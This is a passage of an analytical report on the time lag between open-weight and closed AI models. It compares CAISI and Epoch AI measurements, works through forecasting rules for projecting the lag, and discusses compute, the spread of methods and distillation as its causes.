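Poor hosting is an unlikely cause, because CAISI ran the model on its own rented hardware and first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to check the set-up. An earlier CAISI evaluation also found a lag. According to NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, remained below Claude Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that require acting over many steps, even though Claude Opus 4 was then more than five months old.

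CAISI changed its tests between assessing DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the drop in measured lag from eight months to six may not mean that open models are catching up. The July 2026 assessment, which matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, covers four subjects instead of five and leaves out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of its weakest results.

Scores on the tests that both assessments share suggest that this mattered. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the error. On the science, mathematics and other software tests, the two models are within about two points of each other. GLM-5.2 has a clear lead only on CTF-Archive, 39% to 32%, and CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the tasks. Two such similar models, released less than two months apart, shouldn't match closed models released four months apart. The change of tests probably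 explains some of the fall from eight months to six, and perhaps most of it.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would make it at most about two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### How joining two headlines creates a collapse

In November 2024 TIME reported on a study by Epoch AI, whose lead researcher, Ben Cottier, said that the best open models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 Epoch AI published an average lag of three months. A straight line through these two figures reaches zero around the end of February 2026, but in May 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

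The collapse comes from splicing, the error of joining results from different measures as if they formed one series. The three-month figure is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, not a measurement for October 2025, and that period includes the whole year in which the earlier study found a lag of twelve months.

The two studies nearly agree where they can be compared directly. In the 2024 study, open models matched the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the October 2025 study, they matched it after about 14 months, with DeepSeek-V2.

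The headline figures differ because the studies summarised the history in different ways. The 2024 study compared models one benchmark at a time and found lags of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues note. The 2025 study combined the benchmarks into an index and counted an open model as level with a closed one if their scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. On that index Llama 3.1 405B had 128 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, had 130, which Epoch AI treated as a tie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 33 days old when Llama 3.1 405B was released, so the same Llama model is an example of a 16-month lag in the 2024 study and a one-month lag in the 2025 study.

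The 2025 study also averaged over score levels instead of days, so the weight of the long lag behind GPT-4 depends on how many points it covers, not how many months it lasted. If the lag is 14 months at one point on the scale and two months at each of the next 11, the average over levels is three months.

### Is three to four months a change?

The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag from three months to four is too small to interpret. The unrounded figure for October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI also changed its method for the May 2026 estimate, averaging over days and using the 5% matching rule.

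Finding out whether the lag grew requires applying a single rule to the whole period. The next table does this with point scores from Epoch AI's index, listing the open-weight models that set a record. As a compromise, the matches for the two DeepSeek-R1 models and Kimi K3 use the September 2026 scores, and the others use the May scores.

| Open-weight model | Release date | First closed match | Lag at release |
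|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1 | 34 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | 28 May 2025 | o1 | 162 days |
| Qwen3, July version | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 229 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 173 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 144 days |

The full column of lags shows no clear decline, but a forecaster who started in December 2025 would see one, because the last four lags fall steadily from 229 days to 144.

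The 229-day lag is also sensitive to small changes in scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Qwen3 by only 0.65 points, and the same closed model was the first to match both. DeepSeek-V3.2's long lag at release therefore mainly reflects the four months between the two releases. In Epoch AI's scores from around December 2025, it was slightly below Qwen3 and would not have entered the list.

Daily lags don't have this problem. The lag on any day in that December is the time since o3's release, whether or not DeepSeek-V3.2 counts as a record. The daily lag averages 5.0 months from 20 January to the end of 2025 and 6.8 months from January to August 2026.

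By this measure the lag grew by almost two months, which fits the WeirdML team's finding. But much of the growth depends on how good DeepSeek-R1 really was. If its score had been just over three points lower, the first closed model to match it would have been o1-mini, and the average lag for 2025 would have been about six months, which would remove more than half of the growth. The evidence for a longer lag in 2026 is therefore better than Epoch AI's two headlines suggest, but not strong.

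### The lag between the US and China

A series of lags for Chinese models is easy to confuse with one for open-weight models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It averaged the lag over days and treated scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which was then eight months old.

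Epoch AI says this lag is close to the one between open and closed models, but its headline estimate of the open-model lag over almost the same period was three months. Differences in matching and averaging probably explain a good part of the discrepancy, and the rest comes from the choice of models. For example, the best open-weight model in July 2024 was Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that tied with the closed leader.

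The WeirdML team repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results were basically the same back to July 2024, but the lag was notably longer before then. A forecaster can therefore use a US–China series as a rough substitute for an open-weight series from mid-2024 onwards, if both use the same matching rule. CAISI's trend lines also compare the two countries, but this makes little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because both are open-weight.

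The two series can separate again because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. One of them, Qwen 3.6 Plus, scored 149.08 when it came out around the end of March 2026. The best open-weight model at the time, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.22.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Two rows in the next table are comparable only if they use the same measure and matching rule. Few pairs meet this condition, but the two daily averages of point scores do, and they are the best starting point for projecting the overall lag. A forecaster who cares about performance on unfamiliar tasks should give more weight to the private benchmarks and to CAISI. Doubleword's average over 18 benchmarks has stayed almost flat, so it is a useful check on any claimed trend.

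| Source | Measure | Matching rule | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average over score levels | Statistical ties count as a match | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, US–China | ECI, daily average | Within one point | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | ECI, daily average | Closed point score at least as high | 20 January to 31 December 2025 | 5.0 months |
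| Calculated from Epoch AI's scores | ECI, daily average | Closed point score at least as high | January to August 2026 | 6.8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, daily average | Open model ahead in at least 5% of resamples | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, stricter version | ECI, daily average | Open model has the higher point score | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 6 months |
| Lambert | Overall judgement | None | February 2026 | About 6 months |
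| WeirdML team, private tests | Thresholds on 8 benchmarks | First model of each kind to cross | May 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| WeirdML team, public tests | Thresholds on 9 benchmarks | First model of each kind to cross | May 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Own index, five subjects | Closed model of similar ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Own index, four subjects | Closed model of similar ability | June 2026 | About 6 months |
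| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index 4.1, at release | Closed score at least as high | April and June 2026 | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
| Doubleword | 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Lag on each benchmark, then averaged | Monthly, to mid-2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Own composite of agentic tests | First open model to pass a chosen closed one | November 2025 to June 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |

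## How to project the series forward

Forecasters use a rule to extend a series of lags, and the choice of rule can affect the forecast as much as the data does. From DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven open-weight models set records on the ECI, with lags at release of 34, 162, 100, 229, 173, 153 and 144 days. If another open-weight model sets a record six months after Kimi K3, in late January 2027, common rules give it a lag of between 79 and 232 days, depending partly on which of the seven lags the forecaster starts from.

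In the formulas below, L is the latest lag, h is the number of months ahead, and b is the average change in the lag per month.

### No change

The simplest forecast for any future month is

lag = L,

which gives 144 days for January 2027. Someone who uses this rule believes either that the lag is as likely to rise as to fall, or that nobody can tell which it will do. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of notes from Duke University, describes the result as a horizontal line from the last observed value, with no drift in either direction.

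A no-change forecast is hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts were no better than assuming no change. *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (Armstrong, 2001) describes Steven Schnaars's test of six methods on 98 annual sales series. The simplest methods, including "next year will be the same as this year", did well, especially when the history was short or unstable. The history of lags is usually both short and unstable.

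The forecaster can also use a recent average instead of the latest lag. Armstrong recommends giving the newest data extra weight only when measurement errors are small and the series is stable, because otherwise a random error in the last observation carries over into the forecast. Small measurement errors can change a lag substantially. A difference of a tenth of a point on the ECI would have changed Kimi K2.5's lag by 58 days. The average of all seven lags is 142 days, almost the same as the latest one, but the average of the last four is 175 days.

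For the lag to stay at 144 days, open-weight models must improve as fast as the closed frontier, which has been gaining about 14 ECI points a year.

### A straight line

A straight line adds the same number of days every month:

lag = L + h × b.

The quickest way to find b, the monthly change in the lag, is to subtract the first lag from the last and divide by the number of months between them. A least-squares fit also uses the points in between. Either way, the forecaster assumes that whatever changed the lag in the past will keep changing it at the same rate.

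The projection depends heavily on where the series starts. Between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K3, the lag fell by 85 days, or 10.9 days a month. Extending that line gives a lag of 79 days in January 2027 and zero in early September 2027. Between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, the lag rose by 110 days, or 6.1 days a month. Extending that line gives a lag of 180 days in January 2027, and it never reaches zero.

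Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, advise using the longest series of relevant data, because anyone who can pick the starting point has a good deal of control over the forecast. They cite a fertility study in which the same kind of model predicted a rise when given five years of data and a fall when given thirty.

The end point matters just as much. In yaroslavvb's series, for example, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in late April 2026. That is a drop of 7.6 months in 16, or 0.475 months per month. If the lag kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero 4.6 months later, around mid-September 2026.

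Then GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June with a lag of 3.4 months. A line from DeepSeek-V3 to GLM-5.2 falls by only 0.36 months per month and reaches zero in late March 2027. One new release, less than two months after the previous one, made the projected date of parity about six months later. The September date has since passed, and in December Raschka still found a lag of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

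The first line was a poor choice even before GLM-5.2 appeared. It runs from a lag of 9.8 months to one of 2.2, the largest and smallest that yaroslavvb found among 23 record-setting open-weight releases. Extreme values in a noisy series are usually due partly to luck, so a line between them tends to exaggerate the trend, and the next value is likely to be less extreme. The line predicted a lag of about 1.4 months for mid-June, but the actual lag was 3.4. A forecast that the lag would stay at 2.2 months would also have been too low, but closer.

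The starting value is doubtful too, because Epoch AI's scores put DeepSeek-V3 only 3.4 months behind. Doubleword's line, which reaches zero on 3 December 2026, uses the same Artificial Analysis index as yaroslavvb's series and has the same weaknesses.

A curve that gets steeper over time is riskier still. Armstrong reviewed eight studies of forecasts that allowed a trend to speed up or slow down. Allowing for such changes improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five.

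### A damped trend

A damped trend starts out like a straight line and gradually flattens:

lag = L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × b.

The damping parameter φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1, and each month's change is φ times the change in the month before. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, developed and tested the method. With φ = 0 it gives the no-change forecast, and with φ = 1 it gives a straight line. For values in between, the forecast levels off at

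L + b × φ / (1 − φ).

*Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) interprets φ for a series whose trend holds steady for a stretch, then suddenly changes to a new one. In such a series, φ/(1 − φ) is the average number of periods before the trend changes. The formula for the final level contains the same fraction, so the total forecast change equals the monthly trend times the number of months the trend is expected to last.

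That makes φ easy to choose by hand. A forecaster who expects the trend to last n more months can set φ = n/(n + 1), so four months gives φ = 0.8. With the monthly trend of −10.9 days from December 2025, the lag then falls by 8.7 days in the first month and 7.0 in the second. It reaches 112 days after six months and eventually settles at about 100. With the upward trend from January 2025, the same φ gives a lag of 162 days after six months and a final level of 168.

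Software normally estimates φ from the data, but seven unevenly spaced lags are too few for that. The forecaster has to choose a value and should state both it and the length of a period, since a φ of 0.8 per month is about the same as 0.51 per quarter.

Damping alone doesn't keep a forecast above zero. If three half-yearly lags fall from 9 months to 7 to 5, a forecast with a φ of 0.8 per half-year eventually falls to minus 3 months.

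Gardner and McKenzie compared damped and straight-line trends on 1,001 series, mostly of sales, economic statistics and population. Damping reduced the average error from 8.7% to 8.3% one step ahead, and from 24.8% to 21.7% at 18 steps. Most of the benefit came at long range, where straight lines tended to overshoot. In a review of eight papers, Armstrong and colleagues found that damping reduced errors by an average of 12%.

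None of these series measured lags between AI models, and most were probably much longer than seven observations. But the reason for damping, that erratic trends often don't last, applies at least as strongly to a lag that has changed direction within 18 months.

Damping can also be a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of a trend not to damp without a good reason, because it held for half a century and its causes seemed likely to persist. Gardner and McKenzie found that a rival system that damped every trend fell well short when a series had a strong trend. A forecaster who wants to project the lag as a straight line would similarly need a long record and a cause that will continue.

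Sometimes the forecaster expects the lag to move against its recent trend. For example, the last four lags may have fallen, but new limits on Chinese developers' access to chips might push the next one up. Armstrong and colleagues call this a contrary series and recommend damping the trend heavily or ignoring it. In one set of tests on such series, ignoring the trend reduced forecast errors by 17% one step ahead and by 43% at long range. Gardner doubts that people can apply this rule reliably, because they would have to predict changes in the underlying causes or notice them as they happen.

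### Repeated halving

Another rule cuts the lag by the same percentage in each period:

lag = L × (1/2)^(h/H),

where H is the number of months in which the lag halves. From DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K3 the lag fell by 37% in just under eight months, so H is 11.7 months and the forecast for January 2027 is 101 days.

Armstrong considers a constant percentage decline the more cautious choice for a series that is falling sharply towards a natural zero, because the decline slows over time and never takes the series to zero or below. For a growing series he prefers a straight line, which adds the same amount each period, since percentage growth soon produces unrealistically large values. Percentage growth applied to the rise since DeepSeek-R1 gives a lag of 232 days in January, compared with 180 for a straight line.

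The lag could fall below zero, though, because open-weight models could take the lead. A forecaster who repeatedly halves the lag rules this out.

Cloutier and colleagues halve the lag once per era instead of once every set number of months. They measure each era's lag from the release of its first important closed model until an open-weight model catches up with it. In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI offered that model to developers. The lag was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the agentic era. Another halving would give 2.4 months for the next era. The rule doesn't predict when that era will start, so it can't produce a calendar date by itself.

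The 8.5-month lag depends on which DeepSeek model is counted as catching up with o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues use the May 2025 update of R1, because the original was still 12.1 points short on their composite of reasoning tests. The WeirdML team and Raschka found that the original R1 had already matched o1-preview in January, after 4.3 months. If 4.3 replaces 8.5, the three catch-up times are 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months. The lag then drops sharply and rises slightly, so there is no steady halving to extrapolate.

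The May model is a reasonable choice for tests on which the January model fell short. But a three-point trend is a weak basis for a forecast if changing one model removes it. Armstrong considers any extrapolation from fewer than about five observations risky.

The trend also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. On the same composite, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) scored 94.1, roughly matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o (May 2024), the last frontier model of the early scaling era. If the first era's catch-up time is this gap of about seven months instead of 17, the lag rises to 8.5 months in the reasoning era before falling to 4.8.

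Closed developers also sped up their releases. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the average time between models from OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each catch-up time by the interval for its era gives a lag measured in closed releases:

| Era | Catch-up time | Average time between closed releases | Lag in releases |
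|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic, Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agentic, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

By this count, open-weight models have not been gaining on closed ones. They trailed by two to four closed releases in every era, and by the most in the latest one. Recent releases may each be a smaller step forward, so this doesn't prove that open-weight models fell further behind. But it suggests that part of the halving reflects a faster release schedule across the industry. If so, another halving would require closed developers to release models about every 25 days.

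### Two separate trends

All the rules so far extend the lag itself. The forecaster can instead project the closed and open frontiers separately and work out the lag from the two lines.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend splitting a series into parts and forecasting each separately when different forces push the series in opposite directions. Their example is road deaths, which rise as people drive more miles and fall as cars and roads become safer. Forecasting miles and deaths per mile separately lets the analyst use what is known about each. In one study, splitting reduced errors by 64%, counting only series whose parts were easier to forecast or less erratic than the whole.

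Suppose the closed frontier rises by g_c points a month and the open frontier by g_o. Today, at time 0, their scores are C and O. After t months the open frontier is at O + g_o × t. The lag at that time is how long ago the closed frontier had the same score, so it satisfies

C + g_c × (t − lag) = O + g_o × t.

Rearranging gives

lag = (C − O)/g_c + (1 − g_o/g_c) × t.

The first term is the usual conversion of today's score gap into a lag. The second shows that the lag changes by

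1 − g_o/g_c

months per month. If open-weight models stop improving, g_o is zero and the lag grows by a full month every month. If they improve half as fast as closed models, it grows by half a month. It stays constant only if the two rates are equal, and it shrinks by a month per month if open-weight models improve twice as fast.

When open-weight models are improving faster, a lag of L disappears after

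L / (g_o/g_c − 1)

months. A 10% advantage in speed would take 40 months to close a four-month lag. A forecast of parity within a year therefore implies that open-weight models are improving much faster than closed ones, and the forecaster can check whether they are.

The same assumptions give a forward-looking lag of L × g_c/g_o, so if open-weight models improve faster than closed ones, they will reach today's closed frontier in less than L months.

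The closed frontier rises 14 points a year on the ECI. In the September scores, the open frontier rose from 139.72 points with DeepSeek-R1 to 151.00 with Kimi K2.6 fifteen months later, or about 9 points a year. At these rates, the lag should have grown by 0.35 months per month, or about 5.3 months over that period. The lag at release grew by 3.9 months, from 34 days to 153. The two figures differ because the calculation replaces the closed frontier's steps with a smooth line.

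Starting later changes this result too. From DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI's May scores show a rise of 13.4 points a year, which would leave the lag almost constant. Yet the measured lag fell from 229 days to 153 between the two releases. Much of that fall probably came from the timing of jumps in the closed frontier, because open and closed models were improving at nearly the same rate. The main advantage of using two trends is that it can show when a falling lag doesn't come from open-weight models improving faster.

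The method depends on the rates being steady on the chosen scale. Time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, tend to double at regular intervals, so forecasters usually work in doublings instead of hours. The rate is then one divided by the doubling time.

### Mozilla's time-horizon trends

Mozilla published two such trends in September 2026, using time-horizon measurements from the organisation METR. Open-weight models doubled their time horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. Open-weight models lagged by 4.4 months. The report does not give a date for parity, but these numbers imply one.

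The ratio of the two rates is 5.5/3.9, or 1.41, so the lag shrinks by 0.41 months each month. It reaches zero after 4.4/0.41, or about 10.7 months, in the summer of 2027.

Calculating with task lengths gives the same answer. The length of task that closed models can handle grows by a factor of 1.74 over the 4.4-month lag, so when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 6.9 hours. After another 10.7 months at Mozilla's rates, both would reach about 46 hours.

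Parity that soon looks unlikely. At Mozilla's rates, the overall lag would have fallen by about four months between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Instead, the average daily lag based on Epoch AI's point scores rose from 5.0 months in 2025 to 6.8 months in the first eight months of 2026.

As another check, extending the two trends backwards gives a lag of 9.3 months in September 2025 and 12.6 months in January 2025. But in January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 came unusually close to the closed frontier on several other measures. Both findings could be right if R1 was weaker on the long software tasks that METR uses. In that case, Mozilla's trend applies to that kind of task and shouldn't be used to forecast the overall lag.

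The open-weight trend may also depend on very few models. A reader's May 2026 comment on *How far behind are open models?* noted that METR had not evaluated a Chinese model since Kimi K2 in November 2025. Kimi K2 had a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier. That gap agrees with the lag of about 8.5 months that Mozilla's rates imply for November 2025. But it comes from only one model, and Mozilla may have used that model to fit the trend.

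Small errors in the doubling times change the forecast a lot because it depends on the difference between them. If open-weight models double every 4.5 months instead of 3.9, parity takes 20 months. The closed rate matters just as much. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 for the leading models, which are mostly closed. If we use that figure for closed models and keep Mozilla's other two numbers, parity takes 43 months.

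Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction." Elsewhere in the report, it says the gap resets with every release cycle, and if so, two steady trends describe the gap poorly.

The trends also can't continue long after parity. A year later, open-weight models would be almost five months ahead and still pulling away. Anyone who finds that implausible has to expect the open-weight trend to slow or the closed one to speed up at some point, and there is no particular reason to expect that only after the lag reaches zero.

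### Comparing the rules

Applying the rules to the ECI lags gives these forecasts for a record-setting open-weight model released in late January 2027. The two-trend forecasts use the open frontier's rate up to Kimi K2.6.

| Rule | Formula | Series starting December 2025 | Series starting January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | L | 144 days | 144 days |
| Straight line | L + h × b | 79 days | 180 days |
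| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | L + (φ + … + φ^h) × b | 112 days | 162 days |
| Constant percentage change | L × (1/2)^(h/H), or the equivalent growth | 101 days | 232 days |
| Two trends | L + h × (1 − g_o/g_c), in months | 152 days | 209 days |

Changing the starting date moves the forecast by at least 50 days under every rule except no change. Damping reduces this sensitivity, and the two damped forecasts fall on either side of the no-change forecast and average 137 days. About 140 days is therefore a sensible central estimate for a forecast six months ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend combining forecasts from different extrapolation methods, though they found only one study that measured the benefit, which was a 16% reduction in error.

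A forecaster who predicts a lag other than 140 days should say how fast the open and closed frontiers would have to improve to produce it. For example, the lag would have to fall by 65 days in six months to reach the straight-line forecast of 79 days. Open-weight models would have to improve about 36% faster than closed ones, or roughly 19 points a year if the closed frontier keeps improving by 14 points a year. Between December 2025 and April 2026, open-weight models improved at a rate of 13.4 points a year.

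Forecasts beyond early 2028 extend further ahead than the 18 months the series covers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend damping the trend towards zero in such cases, which brings the forecast close to no change. Gardner considers this too cautious as a general rule. He regularly forecasts how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers will redeem, and mergers and policy changes often leave him with little relevant history but strong reasons to expect growth. A long-range trend in the lag would need similar reasons to support it, because the seven measurements don't show a consistent direction.

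## What produces the lag: computing power, spread of methods and distillation

A no-change forecast of about 140 days is based on the assumption that the causes of the recent lags will persist. In that time, an open-weight developer has to find out how a closed developer got its result, gather enough computing power to repeat it, train a model and publish the weights.

Closed developers also wait between training a model and releasing it. Because the count starts on release day, their wait shortens the measured lag:

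lag = time between the two models finishing training + open developer's wait − closed developer's wait.

Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and they estimate a wait of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that its training ended in mid-February 2026. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models had matched GPT-4 about 14 months after its release, or about 21 months after its training ended. A shorter wait before a closed model's release makes the measured lag longer, so it can't explain why lags have fallen since GPT-4.

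The open developer's steps can also overlap. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is little time to work out a method, train a model and publish it. But Cloutier and colleagues point out that every major lab was publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024, so DeepSeek didn't have to start from nothing when o1-preview appeared.

### How long a compute shortage lasts

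The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. A developer with the same methods but a tenth of the leader's computing power can therefore match the leader's current model once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the developer's computing power also triples every year, the combined gain is 18-fold a year and the wait drops to 9.6 months.

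In general, with a disadvantage of R, an annual efficiency gain of a and annual growth in the follower's compute of g,

lag in months = 12 × ln R / (ln a + ln g).

| Follower's compute disadvantage | Lag if its compute stays fixed | Lag if its compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 15.4 months | 9.6 months |
| 30 times | 22.8 months | 14.1 months |

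Because of the logarithm, a large advantage in computing power gives a fairly small lead in time. If compute triples yearly, each doubling of the disadvantage adds only 2.9 months to the lag. Lambert would have expected the top American companies to pull away, since they have vastly more resources, but they haven't. He wonders whether the logarithmic relationship is the reason, and based on Ho and colleagues' estimates, it could be much of the reason. On their scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about eight and a half months.

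The real disadvantage in computing power is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That is a 14-fold shortfall, which would mean a lag of 11 months with compute tripling. But the formula uses the ratio between training runs, not data centres, and developers divide their computing power between training, experiments and serving customers.

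In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model from September 2025, used 3.8 × 10^24. Those Claude models therefore took at most about 26 times as much computing power to train, and many must have taken much less than that. "Most" allows for exceptions, and in a reply on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations.

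The average daily lag on the ECI was 6.8 months in the first eight months of 2026, shorter than the 9.6 months that a tenfold disadvantage would produce. Several things could fill the difference:

- The disadvantage in training runs may be only about fivefold, which gives 6.8 months with compute tripling.
- Followers may gain efficiency faster than sixfold a year. With a tenfold disadvantage, they would need about 19-fold.
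- Public benchmarks may flatter open-weight models. On private benchmarks the WeirdML team found a lag of 8 to 10 months, which corresponds to a disadvantage of seven to eleven times and leaves nothing to explain.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, because they had only three families of Llama models from which to estimate how much extra compute helps. If the follower's compute stays fixed, a tenfold disadvantage lasts seven months at the 50-fold rate and forever if efficiency doesn't improve. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they estimated a ninefold rate. They also left out distilled models, because part of the computing behind such a model was done in someone else's data centre. A follower that distils can therefore improve faster than their rate, which makes the 19-fold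 rate less surprising.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of given quality about threefold a year. That number doesn't belong in the formula, which concerns training. They also found that running the best models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In their data from November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle cost, while closed models mostly held the top scores, so a shortage of computing power may matter most for the highest-scoring models.

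### How fast methods spread

The formula treats every improvement as available to everyone at once. In practice a follower learns about it after some delay d, and the lag becomes

lag = (ln R + d × ln a) / (ln a + ln g),

with the lag and the delay both in years. If compute is fixed, a month of delay adds a month of lag. If the follower's compute triples yearly, a month of delay adds about 0.6 months, because the extra hardware makes up for some of the ignorance.

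A lag of 6.8 months can result from a fivefold compute disadvantage with no delay, a threefold disadvantage with a delay of three and a half months, or equal compute with a delay of 11 months. The measured lag alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but they would respond differently to events. A leaked recipe, for example, would shorten the lag a lot in the 11-month case and not at all in the case with no delay.

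Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities makes the delay look more important than it did a year ago. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations. This would help a developer with few chips only if it could find out how to do the same, which also takes computing power. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training use so much of it.

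Model designs spread more easily than training data, because a research paper can describe a design, while a company that has spent years collecting and cleaning text has no reason to publish it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the same split holds at the frontier, open-weight developers can copy designs quickly and still trail on data. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because its largest models used only about 10^19 operations, far below frontier scale, and it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

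Knowing a method may also help a small developer less than a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10% of the computing power in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale because they had too little data to test anything else. If many improvements behave like Davidson's example, the table understates the lag of a developer with small training runs.

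Sharing between developers also speeds the spread of methods. Lambert describes Chinese labs as deliberately building on one another's published work, whereas in Silicon Valley technical secrets pass between friends after office hours. When one Chinese developer works out a method, its competitors can start from there, so the time they take to learn it depends on the fastest of them.

### What copying can do

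Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of a closed developer's data and training without revealing the developer's methods. The follower sends many questions or tasks to the stronger model, keeps the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The closed developer has already done the expensive part, which was finding out by trial and error what a good answer looks like.

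In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Reuters reported in November that one US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

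Lambert's view lies between these. In February he thought a large portion of the catch-up was probably due to constant distillation from the best available closed models, but he expected distillation to matter less with the rise of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, so a teacher's finished answers are a poorer substitute for the model's own attempts. By the summer, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he called distillation "not a panacea" and predicted that changes to it, such as regulation, would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

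The compute formula gives a rough upper limit on how much distillation shortens the lag. If Chinese developers have a tenfold compute disadvantage and their compute triples yearly, the formula predicts a lag of 9.6 months. The measured lag was 6.8 months, so if distillation explained the whole difference, it shortened the lag by just under three months. If their compute is fixed, the limit is over eight months. Attributing most of the catch-up to distillation therefore requires a low estimate of how fast Chinese developers are adding computing power.

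Copying alone can't make open-weight models the leaders, because a developer can't start copying a model until it has access, and then it has to collect the model's answers, train on them and publish. Doing these steps faster shortens the lag but can't eliminate it. If they take two months, a developer that only copies will always be at least two months behind.

For a developer that copies one model and does nothing else, this seems right. Real developers have ways around it:

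- They can copy several teachers. Suppose one closed model scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 90. Each averages 75. A student that gets 85 in both has learned nothing its teachers didn't know, and it beats both on the average.
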